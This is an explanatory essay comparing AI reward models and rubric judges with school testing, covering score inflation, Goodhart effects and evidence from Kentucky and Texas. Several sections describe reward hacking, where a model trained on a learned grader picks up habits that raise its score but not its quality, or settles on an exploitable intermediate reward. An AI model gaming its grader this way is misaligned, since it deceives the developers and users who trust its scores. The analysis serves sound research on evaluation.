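# Learned evaluators that steer the systems they grade

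## Learned graders and the learners they train

A learned evaluator, or grader for short, is a model trained to score the work of others. Graders include the reward models that score a chatbot's answers during its training, the automatic essay scorers that some schools use, and AI judges, which are general language models instructed to mark answers. A grader can simply measure, but very often its scores also change whoever did the work. A pupil with a poor mark writes the next essay differently, and a training algorithm adjusts a language model's parameters to make answers like the well-scored ones more common. The pupil and the language model are both learners. The target is the whole range of skill or quality that people take the score to show.

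The running example is an essay grader. A school district uses it to mark practice essays and, later, an exam that counts. An AI company uses it to train a language model to write. After some months, the pupils and the language model both get higher scores. Whether their essays have improved by as much depends on where the scores come from and how they affect the learner.

### Where the scores come from

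Most reward models start from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the reward model learns to predict the pick. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, begins with an ordinary language model. Engineers add a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number, the score *r*. They then assume that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the two scores, by a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

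$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the grader gives essay A a score of 2 and essay B a score of 1, the formula puts the chance that a reader prefers A at about 73%. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader assigned to the reader's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reader picked A and 1.31 if the reader picked B, so a wrong prediction changes the scores more than a right one. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, learned from about 33,000 prompts. People ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

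The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a school mark tied to a published standard. The comparisons record which essay a reader preferred, but not why. If the longer essay usually won, a grader can predict the winners fairly well from length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists response length, formatting quirks and the biases of the human raters among the superficial features that reward models overfit.

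An AI judge doesn't have to be trained on its own set of comparisons. Someone writes a prompt telling a language model how to mark, adds the answer or answers, and reads the verdict. Lambert reprints an early and influential prompt of this kind, which asks for an impartial choice between two answers based on factors such as accuracy and depth, and warns against favouring the longer answer or the one that comes first. Much of the appeal of AI judges is their price. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent.

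A rubric makes the marking more explicit. It is a list of criteria with weights, often written separately for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria per question, working from a reference answer, and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of their method the judge answers yes or no on each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

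$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *c* is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise. Suppose the essay rubric has four items, with the weights Gunjal and colleagues used: a clear thesis (essential, 1.0), evidence for each claim (important, 0.7), a reply to one objection (optional, 0.3) and no factual errors (pitfall, 0.9). An essay that meets every criterion except evidence scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. A blank page also makes no factual errors, so a judge that applied the last item literally would give it 0.31. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses negative weights for faults, but its formula also gives credit for every fault avoided, so the same arithmetic applies.

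Instead of adding up points, Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This did best in their tests, although it hides how the criteria were traded off. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, used a method from school testing. Item response theory treats each yes or no as evidence about one underlying quality, much as an exam board infers a pupil's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. That works when the criteria all measure the same quality, which may not hold for essays, since a pupil can argue well and spell badly.

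### How scores change a language model

Reinforcement learning is the step that turns scores into changed behaviour. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues it ran as a loop. The model under training, a small open one called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to a prompt. A judge scored them against the rubric. The algorithm then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better-scored answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the loop went on to further prompts. Lambert writes the core of the update as

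$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters θ to make answer *y* to prompt *x* more probable. The factor Ψ sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. In the method that Gunjal and colleagues used, Ψ is positive for answers that scored above their group's average and negative for those that scored below it.

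The score applies to the whole answer, so if the best of 16 essays has a sharp argument and also opens with a quotation, the update makes both habits more likely. Over thousands of essays, chance associations tend to cancel out, and the habits that remain are those that go with high scores. The update treats a habit that improves the essay the same way as one that only improves the score. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that higher rewards from the judge reflect better fulfilment of the rubric. It tests this by removing the evidence that a criterion requires and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

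Engineers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the learner's probabilities for its own answers have moved from those of the model it started as. A heavier penalty keeps the learner closer to its original way of writing but leaves it less room to raise its score.

Training of this kind works, at least by some measures. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's 1-to-10 scores alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and scored the test answers. The model had not seen the physicians' rubrics before, but it had already been trained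 on this judge's scoring. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is easier to trust because that test has an answer key.

### How tests change a classroom

Schools had a version of this loop long before language models existed. A test meant to measure pupils begins to shape lessons once its results have consequences, because teachers and pupils prepare for it. Language testers call this effect washback. Green's *IELTS Washback in Context* traces it to a gap between preparing for the test and preparing for university. Many universities use IELTS, an English test, to control entry, but the skills that raise an IELTS writing score only partly overlap with those a student needs at university.

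Most researchers use the word neutrally. A test can motivate pupils and give teachers clearer aims, and if the essay exam rewards evidence, some pupils will learn to use evidence. But Green cites a two-year study of US primary schools which found that testing programmes cut teaching time, restricted the curriculum and limited teaching methods. Green also acknowledges that good evidence was scarce and that much of the case against tests was anecdotal. A test affects pupils through teachers, textbook publishers and school administrators, so it is hard to tell how much of any change the test itself caused.

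In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) judges a test's stakes by whether educators feel strong pressure to raise scores, with or without an official penalty. In the decades after the Second World War, US publishers sold tests such as the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills mainly as a way to diagnose pupils' strengths and weaknesses. Koretz describes how the pressure then grew, from the minimum-competency tests of the 1970s to sanctions for schools and later for individual teachers.

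The effect of a reward on writing is much easier to establish in language models than in pupils, because no teacher or publisher comes between the reward and the update. Researchers can also rerun the training with a different grader, which no school district can do with a cohort of children. However, parents, friends, other subjects and perhaps some interest in writing well also influence a pupil, while a model in this phase of training has only the score and, usually, the KL penalty.

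Green reports that the education researcher Dylan Wiliam considers a test valid if one would be content for teachers to teach to it. This standard fits both cases, though Wiliam grants that no test fully meets it. Anyone who trains a model on a reward in effect assumes that their grader comes close enough.

### Measuring, training and choosing what to practise

The essay grader can serve three purposes. The district can use it to measure how well pupils write. Its scores can also train the learner, either as marks that pupils care about or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Finally, it can choose what the learner practises next, for instance by assigning exercises on paragraphs to a pupil with low marks for structure.

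Moving a grader from evaluation to training takes almost no effort. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which also retrains its rubric writer as the model improves, notes that the same rubric score can serve as an evaluation metric and as a reward. *Autorubric* (2026) presents an evaluation toolkit and, as an application, trains a model on its scores, for about $12 in judging costs. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts stayed unmet. A check with a second judge gave a result in the same direction, but it is weak evidence because the check changed the answers as well as the judge.

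A learned grader's least familiar job is choosing what the learner practices on. Lambert explains that in standard training from human feedback, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's answer doesn't influence the next prompt. The grader still affects which of those prompts the learner learns from. When the update depends on how each answer compares with others in its group, a group of 16 answers with identical scores produces no update, so the learner learns only from prompts where the grader scores the answers differently. Some newer systems build on this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a generator refines the grading criteria based on the learner's latest answers and discards any criterion that doesn't distinguish between them.

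A grader that guides learning needs wider coverage than one that only measures it. *Formative Evaluation Instruments*, an article on classroom testing, argues that an end-of-course test may sample from the skills taught, but a test that guides a pupil's next steps has to examine every one of them. If an essay grader never assesses how pupils handle sources, its feedback will never direct them to practise that skill. If the same grader also marks the exam, nobody will be able to tell from the scores that the skill was left out.

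### Early warnings

E. F. Lindquist, one of the founders of standardised achievement testing in the US, described the problem in 1951, in a passage that Koretz quotes. Lindquist claimed that the continued, widespread use of a test tends to weaken the correlation between its scores and what they are meant to show, because the rewards and penalties attached to scores tend to make the tested behaviour "become the real objective of instruction". The essay grader's scores could therefore be a good guide to writing in the first year and a worse one in the fifth, even if the grader didn't change. Koretz adds that Lindquist wrote when the stakes of testing were very low.

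The British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar remark in 1975 about monetary policy. Central banks had found that certain measures of the money supply moved in step with the wider economy, and had begun to use them to guide policy. Goodhart claimed that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". There was some evidence for a milder version of this claim. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a 1985 comparison of developed economies, which found that in each country the money measure targeted by policy had a different relationship to the economy than the untargeted measures did. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, was written by others in the 1990s, in work on audits and examinations.

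Writing in 1976 about the evaluation of social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to test items.

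Lindquist and Goodhart were mainly concerned with measures becoming uninformative. Campbell also claimed that the teaching itself gets worse. This stronger claim needs separate evidence, because an essay score can become uninformative while pupils' writing stays as good as it was. None of the three estimated the size or speed of the effect.

AI researchers also met the problem early, and partly forgot it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text. In the 2010s researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on metrics that counted words shared with a reference text, and got disfluent output with high scores. Work on reward models then developed largely separately from this research. In Gehrmann's count of papers from 2021 to 2025,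 fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. The count is rough because it relies on keywords in titles and abstracts, but the separation also showed up in the journals and conferences that each field cites.

Gehrmann also ran a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where nobody had tried one. On translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better version 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, and into German it came within a point of the best model. On translations into English, it lost by 12 and 18 points. The results are mixed, but respectable for a small, old model. Gehrmann wants the two fields to work together more closely but not merge, partly because of Goodhart's law. Once a metric has been used as a reward, it is a poor choice for checking the effects of that reward.

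## What a score measures and what it is taken to show

An essay score is a single number, but writing well takes many skills, and a pupil can improve at some while neglecting others. *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposed a way to think about how much of a rise in scores reflects better performance overall. Education researchers still use it. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter in the current edition of the field's standard reference work, *Educational Measurement*, builds on a later version of the framework.

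### Two sets of weights

Koretz and colleagues treat performance as a collection of elements, meaning anything about a test that affects a pupil's result or the conclusions people draw from it. Each element has two weights. Its test weight, *w*, is how far the score moves when performance on that element changes. Its inference weight, *v*, is how much the element matters to the target. Koretz describes the weights in words, but they translate directly into sums. If *p* is a learner's performance on element *k*, then

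$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k \qquad\qquad \text{target} = \sum_k v_k\,p_k$$

Write Δ for the change in performance over a period of practice. As long as the weights stay the same, subtracting the values before practice from those after it gives the two gains, and the difference between the gains is the inflation:

$$\text{score gain} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k \qquad \text{target gain} = \sum_k v_k\,\Delta_k$$

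$$\text{inflation} = \sum_k (w_k - v_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The two sums need a common scale. A convenient one makes each set of weights add up to 1 across the skills in the target, so that a learner who improves by one unit on every skill gains one unit on each sum. An element then contributes to inflation only if its two weights differ and the learner's performance on it changes, so a badly weighted test doesn't distort the gains as long as nobody adapts to it.

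Suppose four writing skills matter equally: structure, grammar, handling sources and answering objections. The essay grader scores only structure and grammar. Over a year of practice, the pupils improve at those two and get slightly worse at the others.

| Element | *v* | *w* | Change | Score gain | Target gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
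| Grammar | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Handling sources | 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Answering objections | 0.25 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The score rises by 0.8 and the target by 0.3. The pupils do write better than before, but most of the gain in their scores, 0.5, is inflation. The grader's excess weight on structure and grammar accounts for 0.4 of that, and losses the grader didn't detect account for the other 0.1.

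Real tests can be just as lopsided, often without anyone having chosen the weights. Koretz reports that over five years, New York's eighth-grade English tests gave about 12% of their points to interpreting characters, plot and setting, and about 2% to judging whether information in a text is valid and accurate, though no policymaker seems to have chosen that ratio.

Such gaps are easy to miss before training because skills tend to go together. If any two of the four writing skills correlate at 0.7 in an ordinary class, a grader that ignores half of them will still correlate at about 0.95 with the full target. A district that checked it against expert readers would probably be pleased with it. The correlation can also stay high when scores are inflated. If every pupil makes the gains in the table, every score rises by 0.8 and every target by 0.3, so the pupils keep their order and the correlation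 does not change. Lindquist expected heavy use of a test to weaken this correlation, but Koretz cites a case of severe inflation in which it held steady. Ho and Polikoff agree that evidence gathered when little depends on a test cannot justify its use when a lot does.

Test weights are properties of the grader, while inference weights depend on who reads the score and why. Koretz compares exam questions about the volume of a box. Tenth-graders in Massachusetts received the formula and, usually, a completely full box, so they only had to put in the numbers. Sixth-graders in Singapore had to remember the formula and apply it to partly filled containers of different sizes. The Massachusetts score is fine for a reader who wants to know whether a pupil can use the formula, but too generous for one who concludes that the pupil can solve practical problems about volume.

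An official syllabus doesn't settle what a test score should be taken to show. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires school-leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia, and who expects the same mathematics from all of them even if their schools follow different standards. The target of a reward model trained on readers' preferences is similarly ambiguous. The model may accurately predict which essay readers will prefer and still be a poor guide to which essay is right.

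### Reallocation and coaching

Reallocation moves effort from parts of the target that count little in the score to parts that count more. In the essay example, a teacher might drop a lesson on sources to make room for one on paragraphs. Only shifts within a subject can inflate its score. Cutting art lessons to fit in more mathematics may be a bad idea, but it doesn't change what the mathematics score means. Reallocation within a subject can also be good. If the dropped lesson covered something that hardly matters to anyone, spending the time on paragraphs raises the target as well as the score.

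Coaching teaches incidental features of a test that are not part of the target, such as its format, a quirk of its scoring rubric or a trick for eliminating wrong answers. Suppose the essay grader also gives slightly higher scores to essays that open with a quotation, a feature with a test weight of 0.2 and an inference weight of zero. If coaching raises this feature by 1.5 units, the score gains another 0.3 and the target gains nothing. The total score gain is then 1.1, of which 0.8 is inflation.

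After reallocation, the score can still be accurate for every skill it covers. The pupils did get better at structure, but it would be a mistake to assume that they also got better at handling sources. Coaching can make the score inaccurate even for a skill it covers. Koretz describes a test-preparation book that suggested memorising common Pythagorean triples, such as 3:4:5, to solve problems about right-angled triangles. A pupil who did so could get those questions right without understanding the theorem.

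Aligning a test with the curriculum, so that it includes only material worth teaching, may leave less room for coaching. But alignment doesn't prevent reallocation, because the curriculum contains more than a test can cover. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) concludes that alignment alone can't protect against score inflation. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz pointed out that some of the worst inflation on record came from Kentucky, which based its tests on official standards.

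### Error, bias and real improvement

Inflation affects pupils' scores in the same direction, so unlike random error, it doesn't average out over many pupils. Koretz (2011), in *Measuring Up*, imagines two vocabulary tests that are identical except that one includes the word "feckless" and the other the equally difficult "parsimonious". An applicant who knows only one of the words does better on the test that includes it, but with enough applicants, these random differences average out and the average score is the same on both tests. By contrast, if 10,000 pupils make the gains in the table, their average gain overstates their progress by 0.5, just as each pupil's does.

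Inflation also differs from a constant bias. If a grader gives every essay 0.3 too much in both September and June, the extra marks cancel out when the district calculates the gain. But if it gives extra marks for length, that amounts to a test weight on length, and gains become inflated once pupils start writing more, even if the grader applies exactly the same rule all year.

Real gains are harder to identify. Supporters of test-based accountability hope that teachers will spend more time on teaching, work harder and find better methods, and Koretz accepts that all three are likely to help, at least up to a point. If these changes raise all four writing skills by 0.8, the score and the target both rise by 0.8, so there is no inflation, even though the weights are still as wrong as before. The district can't tell this outcome from the one in the table by looking at the scores alone. It needs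 an audit measure, a second measure of the same target that isn't used in training or rewards. In *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, Koretz and McCaffrey (2005) counted separating real gains from inflation among the most pressing and difficult problems in their field.

### Paying for part of the job

The weights show how much inflation follows from a given set of changes, but not why learners make those changes. Economists have an explanation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who covers both basic skills and higher-order thinking, where a test measures only the basic skills. The employer can pay a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

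$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

*B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The *C* terms describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort rises, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much effort on thinking an extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (*r*).

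With a perfectly accurate test, the denominator is 1. Suppose teaching basic skills and teaching thinking are equally valuable. If each unit of effort on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking, the bonus should be half of what the basic skills are worth. If it displaces a whole unit, the employer should pay a fixed salary with no bonus, however accurate the test is. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be higher than it would be for basic skills alone.

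The case for a fixed salary depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's explicit assumption that people enjoy their work up to a point, so a teacher will teach some thinking skills without a bonus. We need not assume that a language model has such a motive. The nearest equivalent is the behavior it learned before reinforcement learning, which the KL penalty helps preserve.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied the multitask model to AI. They assume that a model in training divides its effort as if it gave each element a mixture of the two weights:

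$$\lambda w_k + (1-\lambda)\,v_k$$

The parameter λ is the degree to which the grader, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the model's behaviour. The paper's distortion index is the mixture divided by *v*. With λ at 0.8 and the weights in the table, the index is 1.8 for structure and grammar and 0.2 for the other two skills. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the model becomes nine times as good at structure as at handling sources, whereas the ideal division of effort would make it equally good at both.

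Wang and Huang prove that a model with a fixed budget of effort never puts more into the unscored elements than the ideal division would, and under mild conditions puts in less. The result compares the model with an ideal rather than with its own past, so it doesn't imply that any skill gets worse. The paper is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that its index predicts how a real reward model will affect a real learner.

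A small error in the weights can have large consequences, because the learner concentrates on whatever earns the most reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can earn a large reward, *M*, by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If a learned reward is correct except that it also grants *M*/20 for being at an intermediate step, the agent earns more on average by staying at that step forever than by pursuing the goal.

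### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. It distinguishes four kinds.

*Regressional* effects arise from selection. Picking the essays with the highest scores also tends to pick those the grader scored too high. If errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a bell curve, an essay that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that recruits by height alone, and suggests that this kind of effect is the easiest to deal with because one can discount high scores in advance. Selection doesn't change the essays, so this isn't inflation in the sense used above.

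*Extremal* effects appear when optimisation pushes the work outside the range in which the score and the target were related. A grader trained on essays of 300 to 800 words may have learned, correctly, that the longer ones were better, but it has no basis for judging an essay of 5,000 words. The sums above assume constant weights, so they are a good guide only to moderate changes.

*Causal* effects come from acting on something that influences the score. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who teaches pupils general test-taking skills. Those skills were part of why pupils who did well on one test also did well on another, so the correlation between the two tests will probably fall. Reallocation and coaching both act on causes of the score.

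*Adversarial* effects involve someone else with goals of their own. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Another is a teacher who coaches pupils because the teacher will earn a bonus. Changing the pupils' marks, when no one else's incentives are involved, is causal manipulation instead.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right for learned graders, because Goodhart's remark was about pressure, and choosing the best of a fixed set of essays doesn't pressure anyone to write differently.

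El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which law applies depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large discrepancies are not especially rare. Neither law applies yet in the essay example, since the target still rises by 0.3. If the losses on sources and objections grew to 0.8 each, the year's practice would have achieved nothing overall, and any greater loss would leave the pupils worse off.

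### From classrooms to AI training

Koretz's account of how test scores become inflated suggests an argument for applying research on schools to AI. It has four premises:

1. The grader samples the target, so that some parts of it count for little or nothing in the score.
2. The sampling is predictable.
3. The learner, or someone acting for the learner, can respond to it.
4. The pressure to raise scores is strong.

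If these conditions inflate scores in schools, and training on a learned grader meets the same conditions, then the scores of AI models should also inflate. Each premise is open to a reasonable objection.

A reward model has test weights even though it reads the whole essay and has no list of questions, because a test weight is only the sensitivity of the score to some element. An engineer can measure the weight of citations by removing them from an essay and seeing how far the score drops. Wang and Huang note that anyone with access to a reward model's internals can calculate such sensitivities directly. The weights will vary from one essay to the next, and many will be small rather than zero, so the model's sampling of the essay is less stark than the sampling in the table.

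Wang and Huang overstate the problem when they argue that a grader which returns a single number controls only one direction of quality, however sophisticated it is, because a single number whose weights matched those of the target would cause no inflation. Their argument about coverage is better. For an AI agent that uses tools, they count at least one element of quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, that makes at least 55 elements for ten tools and 210 for twenty. Unless spending on evaluation grows at the same rate, the grader covers a shrinking share of these elements. They concede that effort on the covered elements may also improve related ones, which would reduce this effect.

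A predictable reward model can inflate a language model's scores even if the language model has no information about it. Koretz told Education Week that test preparation inflates scores only if people know something about the test to come. Teachers use that knowledge to tailor lessons to the test, but reinforcement can have the same effect on a language model without that knowledge, provided the reward model keeps favouring the same habits. An exam board writes at least some new questions every year, while a reward model with fixed parameters applies the same rule to every essay, which makes it more predictable than almost any exam.

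Wang and Huang make the same point in economists' terms: a model need only behave as if it were maximising a weighted sum. They propose estimating λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. This fits the point less well, because a habit instilled by training will probably show up in both cases.

Pupils, unlike language models, usually prepare for a test with a teacher. According to an article published by the AFT, a US teachers' union, administrators often design pacing guides and interim tests to emphasise tested content, so they make many of the decisions that lead to reallocation. Who makes these decisions doesn't affect the arithmetic of inflation, which counts only the changes in skills, but it may affect which changes occur. A teacher can spot a trick in an old exam paper and teach it to a whole class in one lesson, but can also decide not to. A training update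 involves no such judgement, but it can only strengthen habits that the model already shows occasionally. If none of the model's essays opens with a quotation, the grader's bias towards quotations has no effect.

The last objection is that an AI company can train a model for longer, while a school week has a fixed number of hours. Pressure does damage in schools partly because more lessons on structure mean fewer on sources. This difference is a good reason to doubt that a model will lose skills, but a score can be inflated without any losses. If structure and grammar improve by 0.8 and the other skills stay the same, the score rises by 0.8 and the target by 0.4. Inflation is then 0.4, compared with 0.5 in the original example.

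Optimizing an incomplete score causes losses only when the things it measures and the things it omits compete for something scarce. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that works on only some of the things its designers value, when all of them draw on a limited resource. In one example, the designers of a content recommender care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent the user's limited attention, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, the system eventually raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is 14.1. In the paper's simulation, overall value rises for a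 while before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

It isn't obvious how closely a language model in training resembles this recommender. Wang and Huang argue that every answer uses a finite amount of computation. An essay also has a limited length, and the KL penalty discourages every change, so changes that earn reward may displace others. None of these limits seems as tight as a school timetable, and some improvements, such as clearer reasoning, probably help with several skills at once. The comparison with schools therefore gives more reason to expect inflated scores from AI models than to expect the models to lose existing skills.

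## Score inflation in schools

The comparison between classrooms and AI training is useful only if school test scores do become inflated. Few studies have examined this. Koretz points out that relevant data are limited and that policymakers usually have no incentive to help. The existing studies mostly agree that inflation is common and sometimes very large, though its causes are more disputed.

### The logic of an audit

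A pupil who has become better at mathematics should do better on any fair sample of mathematics questions. If scores on a test that counts rise sharply while scores on a second test of the same subject hardly move, much of the rise is probably specific to the first test. The second test is the audit measure. It has weights of its own, *a*, and the gap between the two gains is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_k (w_k - a_k)\,\Delta_k$$

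The difference between the grader's gain and the audit's gain equals the inflation if the audit's weights match the inference weights, *v*. In the essay example, an exam that weighted all four skills equally would show the full inflation of 0.5. If the exam left out sources, as the grader does, and weighted the other three skills equally, it would show a gain of 0.47 against the grader's 0.8, and the district would put inflation at only 0.33. An exam that gave too much weight to sources and objections would overstate inflation.

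The usual check for score inflation in the US is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes every few years. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover far more of a subject than an ordinary test. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it because it doesn't produce scores for individual pupils or schools.

### A district that changed its test

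Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) ran the first study to measure score inflation, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. It was an experiment in a large, poor urban district whose teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another with much the same format, and the researchers took advantage of the change. Both tests reported scores in school years and months. A score of 3.7 was typical of American pupils in the seventh month of third grade, around the time of the district's spring tests.

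In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in third-grade mathematics on the old test. In 1987 it scored 3.7 on the new test, and by 1990 it had risen to 4.3. In the published results, this looked like one bad year followed by a full recovery.

The schools had improved on the new test, but when the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools in 1990, the median school scored 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. The old test's norms were seven years older than the new test's. On newer norms the score was 3.7, about six months below the result on the new test.

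The gap varied widely between schools. One school scored more than three years lower on the old test than on the new one, and five scored at least a year lower. Only five scored higher on the old test, by three months at most.

Other pupils took a test that the researchers had written. It covered the same content as the district's test but included open-ended questions and questions with several right answers. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first worked out equivalent scores using pupils in two other districts, where the district's test did not carry high stakes. In mathematics, pupils in the original district still scored seven months lower on the new questions than on the district's test.

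The reading results were less consistent. Scores on the old reading test also fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but the gap between the two tests in 1990 ranged from zero to three months, depending on the measure. These findings were preliminary and covered one grade in one district, which the researchers had promised not to name. A second district had pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk.

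### State tests against the national test

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a testing programme with rewards and sanctions for schools. Within two years, according to Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP. A real gain of that size would move the median pupil to about the 77th percentile of the original distribution. After three years, the gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

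Kentucky's test consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks, so score inflation isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. Teachers in the state who were surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

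Texas had such large gains on its state test that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the test to graduate, and scores affected the appraisal of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state results with those from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the racial group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The country improved on NAEP by about as much as Texas did.

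The two tests also differed on the gap between white and black pupils, which narrowed on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. It ended up about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because some pupils were already near the top of the state test and had little room to improve. But the same ceiling would have held down the average gain on the state test, so without it the difference in average gains between the two tests could have been even larger.

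Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. The state mathematics test had a correlation of only 0.02 with the other mathematics test across school averages, although the correlation was 0.46 for individual pupils. Equal inflation at every school would not have changed the ranking of schools, so if inflation caused the low correlation, some schools must have had much more of it than others, as in the 1991 experiment. Twenty schools from one part of Texas are too few to be sure, and Klein and colleagues decline to generalise from them.

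Kentucky and Texas attracted researchers because their gains were striking, so they may not be typical. In *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, Ho (2007) looked for every state trend that was comparable with NAEP between 2003 and 2005, and found 82 usable trends out of a possible 200. Most reports at the time compared the percentage of pupils who reached a pass mark, which Ho shows can be misleading. For example, Arizona's fourth-grade reading results on NAEP rose by one percentage point or fell by two, depending on which of three pass marks one used.

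Ho instead estimated *P*, the probability that a random pupil from 2005 outscored a random pupil from 2003. It does not depend on the pass mark or the scale of the test, and a simple formula turns it into something like a gain in standard deviations:

$$V = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If *P* is 50%, there has been no overall change and *V* is zero.

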